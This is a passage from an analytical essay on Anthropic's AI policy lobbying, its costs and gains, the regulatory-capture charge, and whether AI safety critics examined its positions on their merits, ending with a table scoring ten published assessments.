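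The financial cost of the hostility is harder to estimate, because an angry post doesn't itself end a contract. Amodei did take the hostility seriously. A week later he published a statement praising the White House's AI plan and listing Anthropic's partnerships with federal agencies, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). The attack also brought Anthropic some support, including a public defence from the investor Reid Hoffman, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. In August 2026 Sacks criticised Amodei again, saying Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

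Anthropic has had two bigger fights with the government, but neither was over its positions on legislation. The dispute with the Defense Department concerned how the military could use Claude, and led to a federal injunction in March 2026, which Dubach mentions in a blog post about the company. The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Officials said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, thought was impossible. Officials who already resented Anthropic's lobbying may have acted more quickly in both cases, but that is a guess. The Defense Department dispute may be good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for its principles, but it was not a consequence of supporting SB 53.

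Anthropic has also spent money on politics. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. It gave another $20 million on 21 July. Amodei later described this kind of spending as a way to counter Leading the Future, a political fund with billionaire backers who want lighter regulation. Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic was a major donor but far from the only one.

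In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action could use both gifts only for public education and policy work, and not to influence elections. That is narrower than Bloomberg's headline suggests. But if Anthropic pays for the education work, other donors' money is free for campaigns. Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that, a week after the first gift, the group's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a congressional race where opponents had already spent $1.1 million against him. Clark had publicly criticised Bores's bill eight months earlier. Anthropic's choice to fund this group is some evidence that it did not want only weak laws.

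The gifts were politically risky but financially small. $40 million is about 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's value, which Dubach gives as $380 billion. Leading the Future's backers are also spending heavily, presumably because the rules will affect their investments. A large donation therefore shows that the donor wants a result, but it doesn't show the donor's motive.

The lost Chinese revenue is a more direct sacrifice, because Anthropic turned away customers who wanted to pay. But the ban on Chinese-controlled customers also gave Anthropic something to show an unfriendly administration. The Decoder noted that Amodei's hard line on China closely followed Trump's own policy, and Amodei cited the ban in his reply to Sacks. Supporting export controls hurt Anthropic in a different way. Dubach mentions an August 2025 feud with Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers need.

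### What Anthropic may have gained

Anthropic's positions also had benefits, and each benefit makes a sacrifice less revealing, because a profit-seeking company would be readier to make it.

Laws like SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic already did. In its July 2025 comments on the White House plan, Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had voluntary safety frameworks. So a law requiring such frameworks neither burdened Anthropic much nor gave it much advantage over those two rivals. Transformer similarly read the endorsements of the Illinois audit law as a sign that frontier companies did not expect compliance to be burdensome.

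The effect of these positions on recruiting may matter more than their effect on rules. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post presenting Samin's case against Anthropic, describes the company as under strong pressure to appear to share its employees' values because it wants to keep them. On a personal web page, *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, awestover regrets having been too hard on the company and advises people who insist on building more capable AI to do it at Anthropic, partly because of its "expensive signalling" about safety. One page can't show how common this view is among job seekers, but in this case the signalling won Anthropic a recommendation as an employer, which offsets some of what the company gave up.

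Investors don't seem to mind Anthropic's policy positions. Its stock rose sharply on the day in November 2026 when Amodei called for federal regulation, although other news may have contributed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that when Amodei first called for a slowdown that September, Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown usually hurts the leader less than the companies trying to catch up. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but still objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

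Some positions are harder to explain by profit. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a proposal to require outside evaluations every four months, which OpenAI and Google opposed. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the two companies backed opposing bills in that state on who should be liable for an AI catastrophe. The bill OpenAI backed would have shielded developers, including Anthropic, from liability. Liability is a good test because no company can already be complying with a duty to pay for a disaster.

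### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means an industry gets the rules, or the regulator, to serve its interests. Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing this by frightening legislators into passing laws that large companies can afford to follow and startups can't.

Amodei has answered the charge of regulatory capture at least twice. In his October 2025 reply, he said that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. In the December 2026 post, he added that he had read public choice economics, which studies how self-interest shapes government, while working on SB 1047. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but said, without explaining why, that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes basically no sense.

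The thresholds in the laws are a better defence. SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train, while SB 53 and Anthropic's June framework mostly exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic would be subject to all of them, while a 30-person startup building a legal assistant on Claude would have no duties under any. Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's part in the state "frenzy", since many of the laws the moratorium threatened concerned discrimination, rents or privacy and had nothing to do with the company.

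The thresholds don't entirely remove the advantage of size. If complying with a law costs every covered developer $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion spends 0.025 per cent. As a share of revenue, the burden is heaviest on a company that has just grown large enough to challenge the leaders. Anthropic was closer to that position in 2024, when it had 500 employees. By December 2025 it was the fourth most valuable private company in the world, according to Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. As Anthropic grows, a given rule costs it relatively less, so its support for that rule becomes weaker evidence of sincerity.

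The charge fits better for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 Nvidia organised a letter against restricting them. OpenAI and Google signed after some delay, leaving Anthropic the only leading developer that had not. Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, accused Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while wanting to ban everything that makes these models useful. There is a real safety argument for restrictions, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. But Anthropic releases no open-weight models, so restrictions would burden only its competitors, and observers can infer almost nothing about its motives from its support.

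Safety advocates worry about a different kind of capture, in which companies get rules too weak to restrain them. Revenue thresholds don't protect against that. A draft bill that lets developers choose and pay their own evaluators looks like this kind of capture, whatever Anthropic intended.

Amodei asked advocates not to dismiss such positions by reflex. His example was the choice between letting an agency block models at will and making it justify each decision, for instance to a court. He argued that an agency with arbitrary power never has to develop a rigorous process and may end up approving models too easily, even though such power sounds stricter. This is possible, but he named no agency where it had happened. His argument also supports requiring officials to give reasons, which they can do without first getting a judge's permission. Still, he is right that a position can both serve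 Anthropic's interests and be correct.

### A costly position on a weak law

Cost is evidence about why a company took a position, but it is little evidence that the policy is adequate, because a company can sincerely support a law that does not do enough. With SB 53, for example, Anthropic broke with its trade association to endorse the law, and the White House's AI adviser attacked the company by name. Those were real risks for a company that depends on government goodwill.

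Yet the law they supported caps fines at $1 million, requires no independent audits and lets each developer set its own safety standard. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. Sacks still attacked Anthropic, because he objected to states regulating AI at all. He might have responded in much the same way to a stronger bill, and supporting this weak one might have done Anthropic no harm under a friendlier administration.

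The Illinois audit law is stronger, but Anthropic risked much less by supporting it, because OpenAI and nearly all the state's legislators supported it too. Anyone who judged the two laws by what Anthropic risked would think the weaker one was better.

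## Did critics judge these positions on their merits or credit Anthropic by default?

Safety writers have examined Anthropic's positions much more closely when it asked for weaker rules than when it supported rules they already liked. They scrutinized its 2024 letter on SB 1047, its complaints about New York's RAISE Act and its leaked draft bill. Few asked what its endorsement of SB 53 left out, or whether export controls would gain time for safety work. Anthropic has therefore received some credit by default, though less than its harshest critics allege. Some critics have made the opposite mistake and distrusted the company without examining its positions.

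### The charge

A 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued at length that the safety community had supported Anthropic from the start with engineers and money, but was not judging the company on its "original justification for existence", which was to put safety first. The essay called Amodei and his closest colleagues "moderate accelerationists", meaning that they sped up AI while giving safety as the reason.

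Much of the essay's evidence comes from the years Amodei and his group spent at OpenAI. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a model trained on a few dozen chips already counted as large. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. His group also published research on how reliably models improve with more data and computing power, which let competitors see what to do. The researchers argued that somebody else would have built such models soon anyway. In response, the essay cites the journalist Karen Hao's reporting that even Google held back from spending on this scale until ChatGPT appeared.

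The author described the essay as a countercase and "not a balanced analysis". If its claims about OpenAI are right, they are a reason to doubt the founders' judgment, but they don't show whether a 15-day reporting deadline is better than a 72-hour one.

The essay originally discussed Amodei's 2025 article against the moratorium without mentioning that he wanted state laws to cover little besides transparency. When a reader pointed this out in the comments, the essay's author admitted to having "totally skipped over this" and rewrote the passage. Favouritism can't explain why one of Anthropic's severest critics missed the most important condition in the article, but people sometimes overlook the terms of a position simply because they read quickly.

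Mikhail Samin's case, also from 2025, is about whether anyone should take the company's word. His criticisms of its lobbying are part of a longer list:

- Two early investors came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which by its own description did so. Some employees said that holding back had been a priority for a while but never a commitment.
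- Anthropic offered some departing employees agreements that barred them from criticising the company and from revealing the ban. It addressed this in July 2024, after an outsider made the practice public. A co-founder said that some agreements had been unclear, but Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, said that his was explicit.
- Anthropic removed a promise to plan for a pause in training from its safety policy without announcing the change.

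Readers can check the safety policy by comparing its versions, and Nanda is a named witness. The talks with investors are harder to judge, because each side may honestly remember a different conversation. Samin concludes that Anthropic is much closer to an ordinary frontier company than to the one its employees think they joined. That is a good reason to read the text of a bill instead of relying on Anthropic's description, though it doesn't make the company's policy proposals wrong.

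He also asks employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. A similar test is useful for outsiders, because an admirer who can't say what evidence would change their mind is giving Anthropic credit by default.

One researcher replied that "trust" is the wrong word for a company made up of many people with different influence over what it does. The researcher thought most of Anthropic's staff trusted the company too much but didn't have enough time to second-guess its leaders well. Another participant said the leaders had never credibly defended their conduct on SB 1047 as a way of reducing catastrophic risk, and asked what more anyone could be waiting to see.

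That is slightly unfair. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic did argue that early standards might lock in practices that don't work, but it did not estimate whether its amendments would make a catastrophe more or less likely. In 2024, one forum participant found it hard to reconcile Anthropic's belief that catastrophic risks could arrive within one to three years with its opposition to a new regulator. Another reasoned that if very powerful AI was two or three years away, and a competent agency would take as long to build, the state had to start immediately.

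### Friends, jobs, money and access

Anthropic's founders came out of the safety community, so many of the people who judge the company know them. According to the forum essay, Holden Karnofsky, who directed large grants for AI safety, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and used to live with her brother Dario. Karnofsky also advised Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz to invest in the company. These ties gave some influential people a reason to be lenient, but showing that they were lenient would require finding a position that they accepted from Anthropic and rejected from a rival.

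Jobs could influence far more people. The essay criticised 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, for still recommending work at Anthropic, though a reader pointed out that its job board listed only roles with some connection to safety. A 2024 analysis on the same forum observed that many safety advocates dream of joining an AI company's policy team, while in other industries a campaigner who became a corporate lobbyist might look like a traitor. It also warned that employees may avoid confronting their employer even when nobody has told them to hold back. Jeffrey Ding suspected something similar of experts on China. Neither source named anyone who had kept quiet to protect a career, but such silence would be hard to detect.

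Anthropic and the AI safety community also share financial backers. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, and both fund AI safety work. A group that depends on their money might hesitate to attack a company they partly own. The nearest thing to an example is Samin's claim, based on anonymous sources, that unnamed allied organisations held back over SB 1047.

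One example also counts against the money theory. Hashim wrote in October that safety advocates had widely criticised the draft bill, and one of the posts he linked to was by Alex Bores, whose run for Congress had received help from a group that Anthropic funds.

Advocates also have reason to be cautious about criticizing Anthropic when they want its support for a bill. Legislators are less likely to believe that a bill will ruin the industry if a frontier company supports it. Encode had this reason for caution in the autumn of 2026, when it and Anthropic were on the same side in Massachusetts, but its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, still attacked the draft as angrily as anyone.

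All four explanations are plausible, but there is more evidence that bias was possible than that it occurred. Lack of time may matter as much as any of them. Checking an endorsement means comparing several drafts of a long statute, and someone who already likes the bill has little reason to do that.

### The opposite case

The community has never been uniformly friendly to Anthropic. In 2024 *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* argued that a responsible company would clearly warn the public about racing and superintelligence, and say that governments must be ready to intervene quickly in an emergency. After Jack Clark criticised the RAISE Act in June 2025, a forum post told people working on capabilities at Anthropic to stop, arguing that no good account of how the company helps was compatible with its opposing and misrepresenting the bill. In October 2026 Mowshowitz published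 his analysis of the draft bill the day after Politico released the text.

Gold described Anthropic that week as "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab". A good reputation can earn a company credit by default, but it can also draw harsher criticism because people expect more. Hashim's main complaint was that the draft made Anthropic's safety-first pitch seem hollow, a criticism that applies only to a company that has made such a pitch.

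Amodei thinks critics often judge Anthropic unfairly. In his October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, he welcomed harsh criticism and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not receive it almost daily. But he thought much of what Calvin disliked followed from a strategy Anthropic had held for years. In his December post, he complained that advocates misunderstood the company's strategy and dismissed its policy views as corporate interest.

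Some critics did distrust Anthropic by default, though few said so as openly as one did in a forum exchange about Samin's allegations. A participant there called Anthropic's conduct on SB 1047 "basically unforgiveable", and a defender of the company replied that it had tried to replace a strong bill that could not pass with a weaker one that could. The person who answered the defender was sceptical of these claims but said they would probably not evaluate them, because they did not want to become an expert on the subject, and hoped somebody else would look into it.

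The 2024 forum analysis argued that people should, as a general rule, treat frontier companies' policy work as ordinary lobbying, because investors and suppliers of computing power force these companies to pursue profit. It predicted that companies would avoid publishing any policy proposal that might hold back their products. Amodei's November 2026 proposal to let an agency stop a training run is a counterexample, though a company gives up less by publishing a proposal than by obeying a law. The rule is still a sensible reason to read Anthropic's proposals carefully, but a poor reason to reject them, because a company can lobby for good policy.

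Some critics who reject Anthropic's strategy clearly understand it. CA23 describes the strategy as racing to build the most capable AI that Anthropic thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for safety research. The critique gives six arguments in the strategy's favour, including that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. It still calls the strategy deeply flawed, partly because it expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

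### The best of an inadequate field

Mowshowitz takes a middle position, that Anthropic can be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough. He thinks people's opinions of Anthropic depend on how hard they think AI safety is. If it mostly requires competent people who care about it, Anthropic has some mistakes to fix but could succeed. If it is much harder than that, the outlook is grim whichever company leads. Two readers can therefore agree about every clause of the draft bill and still disagree about Anthropic.

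Nate Soares, a longtime AI safety researcher who posts as So8res, applies a stricter standard in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He judges the company by what its leaders claim to believe. They acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others. Soares is unsure whether that justifies building the technology, but he is confident that anyone who builds it must also do everything possible to "change the circumstances". By this standard, a company could support better laws than OpenAI does and still fail badly.

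Anthropic can also get unearned credit when it is compared with OpenAI. One forum participant thought an Anthropic letter on SB 1047 deserved some praise because it was much better than OpenAI's. That is a fair comparison of the two companies, but judging the policy requires comparing the law Anthropic wanted with the law California could otherwise have had.

In late 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Anthropic Against Itself* that Anthropic was trying to play four roles that get in each other's way: developing frontier AI, acting as a neutral authority on what AI is doing in the world, campaigning for particular policies, and keeping its distance from the Trump administration. Leicht thought the roles conflicted even though well-meaning people had made each decision on its merits. He also thought critics exaggerated when they accused the company of fearmongering.

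Suppose Anthropic discovers that its model has helped someone come close to building a biological weapon. Few outsiders could detect this, so the company's warning would be valuable. But legislators who know that Anthropic wants regulation may suspect it of choosing its most frightening evidence, and give the warning less weight. Anthropic then has a reason to publish something more frightening to compensate, which makes them more suspicious, even if every report is accurate.

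Leicht concluded that Anthropic should do less politics and protect its credibility as a source of information, since other groups can lobby but hardly anyone else can see inside a frontier company. He doubted that its lobbying achieved much, because its compromise on SB 1047 had failed and he suspected that SB 53 would have passed without its help. He also expected AI laws to pass increasingly as victories for one side rather than as compromises. The near-unanimous votes for the Illinois audit law in 2026 don't fit that prediction well. His guess that Anthropic might give money to Public First proved correct within months.

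Leicht's account also helps explain some of the praise for Anthropic. People in private policy discussions reason that a bill Anthropic supports can't be too hostile to industry. An advocate may therefore celebrate an endorsement because they expect it to persuade legislators, without believing that Anthropic's judgment makes the bill any better. Outside observers can't distinguish this from giving Anthropic credit by default.

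### Ten assessments

The table applies the four questions from the SB 1047 dispute to ten assessments: whether the assessor examined the text, compared it with a realistic alternative, weighed Anthropic's interest, and changed their view when the facts changed. "Not tested" means that no relevant change in the facts is on record.

| Assessor and date | Position | Text | Alternative | Interest | Changed view | Reasoning |
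|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark, summer 2024 | July letter on SB 1047 | Partly | No | Yes | Not tested | Saw that no official could reject a weak protocol, but overlooked the powers the state would keep |
| Brennan and colleagues, June 2025 | Article against the moratorium | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not tested | Spotted the offer of preemption, but compared it with laws Congress would not pass |
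| Thomas Woodside, 2025 | SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | Not tested | Defended a modest law as a source of evidence for stricter ones; he was also a sponsor |
| Leicht, late 2025 | Support for SB 53 | No | Partly | Yes | Not tested | Asked what the endorsement achieved, not what the law required |
| Mikhail Samin, late 2025 | SB 1047 and RAISE | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Checked amendments against the final bill, but compared Anthropic with an ideal version of itself |
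| Jeffrey Ding, May 2026 | Export controls | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Not tested | Tested the assumptions and accepted that controls might still be worthwhile |
| Nathan Calvin, October 2026 | Draft bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Compared the draft with existing law, weeks after his group had sided with Anthropic in Massachusetts |
| Hashim, 19 October 2026 | Draft bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Compared it with the FRONTIER Act, credited its better clauses and noted the promised revision |
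| Mowshowitz, 20 October 2026 | Draft bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Answered Anthropic's defence point by point and explained why he now expected more |
| Mowshowitz, 27 October 2026 | Export controls | No | No | Yes | Not tested | Credited the cost to Anthropic without discussing the policy, which he had supported elsewhere |

All ten assessments come from named people who explained their reasoning in enough detail to score, and they cover most of the main disputes. Brennan and colleagues and Ding are somewhat outside the safety community, but they examined arguments that few of its members had tested. Scoring involved judgment, and another reader might score several of the assessments differently.

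Eight of the ten assessors weighed Anthropic's interest, more than met any other test. This counts against the charge of default credit, because people who trust a company blindly don't usually ask what it stands to gain. Only four fully compared a position with a realistic alternative, the test met least often. Mowshowitz's assessment of the export controls position comes closest to default credit, but he wrote it a week after his severe review of the draft bill, which suggests that the same person can give a company credit on one subject and examine it closely on another.

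In seven of the ten pieces, the writer examined the text, but ten pieces are too few to show how common this is in the community. Even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with anything from about 40 to 90 per cent of the community doing so. This sample wasn't random, and two of the pieces are by Mowshowitz. People who write long critiques are also more careful than most. Someone who approves of Anthropic by default may like a post, take a job there or say nothing, none of which produces an argument to score. The sample therefore probably makes the community look more careful than it is.

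### Agreement can look like favour

If safety writers already want export controls, their praise when Anthropic supports such controls doesn't show whether they trust the company. To detect favouritism, one would have to see how the same writers respond when a company they distrust takes the same position.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois audit law, which allows a fairly close comparison of how critics treated them. Transformer concluded from both endorsements that the companies did not expect the law to burden them much. On preemption, Hashim noted that Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act were mostly alike, and he criticized only the clause unique to Anthropic's draft. Both examples suggest equal treatment, but they come from the same publication.

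The form of a proposal also affects how closely people read it. A leaked draft gives critics exact clauses to argue over and makes them wonder what else the company is saying in private, while an endorsement is a short statement about somebody else's bill. In the opening paragraph of its SB 53 endorsement, Anthropic called frontier safety "best addressed at the federal level". Readers might have asked which state laws the company would eventually give up, but those who praised the endorsement mostly ignored the line.

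However, secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the July 2024 letter and Clark's posts about the RAISE Act were public and both drew detailed criticism. In those two cases, as with the draft bill, Anthropic seemed to be asking for less than advocates thought they could get. It makes sense for busy people to concentrate on such requests, because a weakening amendment can do damage immediately. But this makes them less likely to notice what is missing from a position they like.

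### Did the critics change, or did Anthropic's proposals?

The draft bill had stricter provisions for developers than SB 53, including outside evaluators and a federal power to block a model, neither of which is in SB 53. If critics had looked only at those provisions, they should have preferred the draft. But the draft would also have cancelled laws that advocates had already won, while SB 53 left other states free to pass stricter ones. A critic who judged each bill by its overall effect could therefore praise the SB 53 endorsement and attack the draft without changing standards.

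The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is a better test because the numbers stayed the same. Advocates accepted them in SB 53 but objected to them in the draft, partly because the draft used them differently. But Mowshowitz also openly raised his standard. He wrote that complaints about the thresholds "were equally valid before", but that the advocates' bargaining position had changed after the recent AI incidents. He added that he would now reject the kind of compromise Anthropic seemed to accept "even if the terms were good".

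Hashim made a similar argument about timing. Obernolte and Trahan had released their discussion draft in June, when AI safety mattered much less in politics. After a summer of incidents and warnings from AI company employees, he thought a federal bill in October should be stronger than theirs, but Anthropic's was weaker. Attitudes had also begun to harden before the leak. On 8 October, Transformer quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in the headline "Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'".

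The critics' central objection hardly changed. In July 2024 they complained that Anthropic would stop the state from acting against a weak safety plan before anyone was hurt, and in October 2026 that its draft would make a dangerous model too hard to block. But by 2026 they could compare Anthropic's draft with three state laws and a stronger federal bill.

Anthropic has also changed its position. Its June 2026 framework included the emergency power to intervene that a critic had called for in 2024, the October draft made that power very hard to use, and Amodei's November proposals strengthened it again. Critics who objected to the draft on its merits should view the November proposals more favorably. Soares and CA23 both published their critiques before those proposals appeared.
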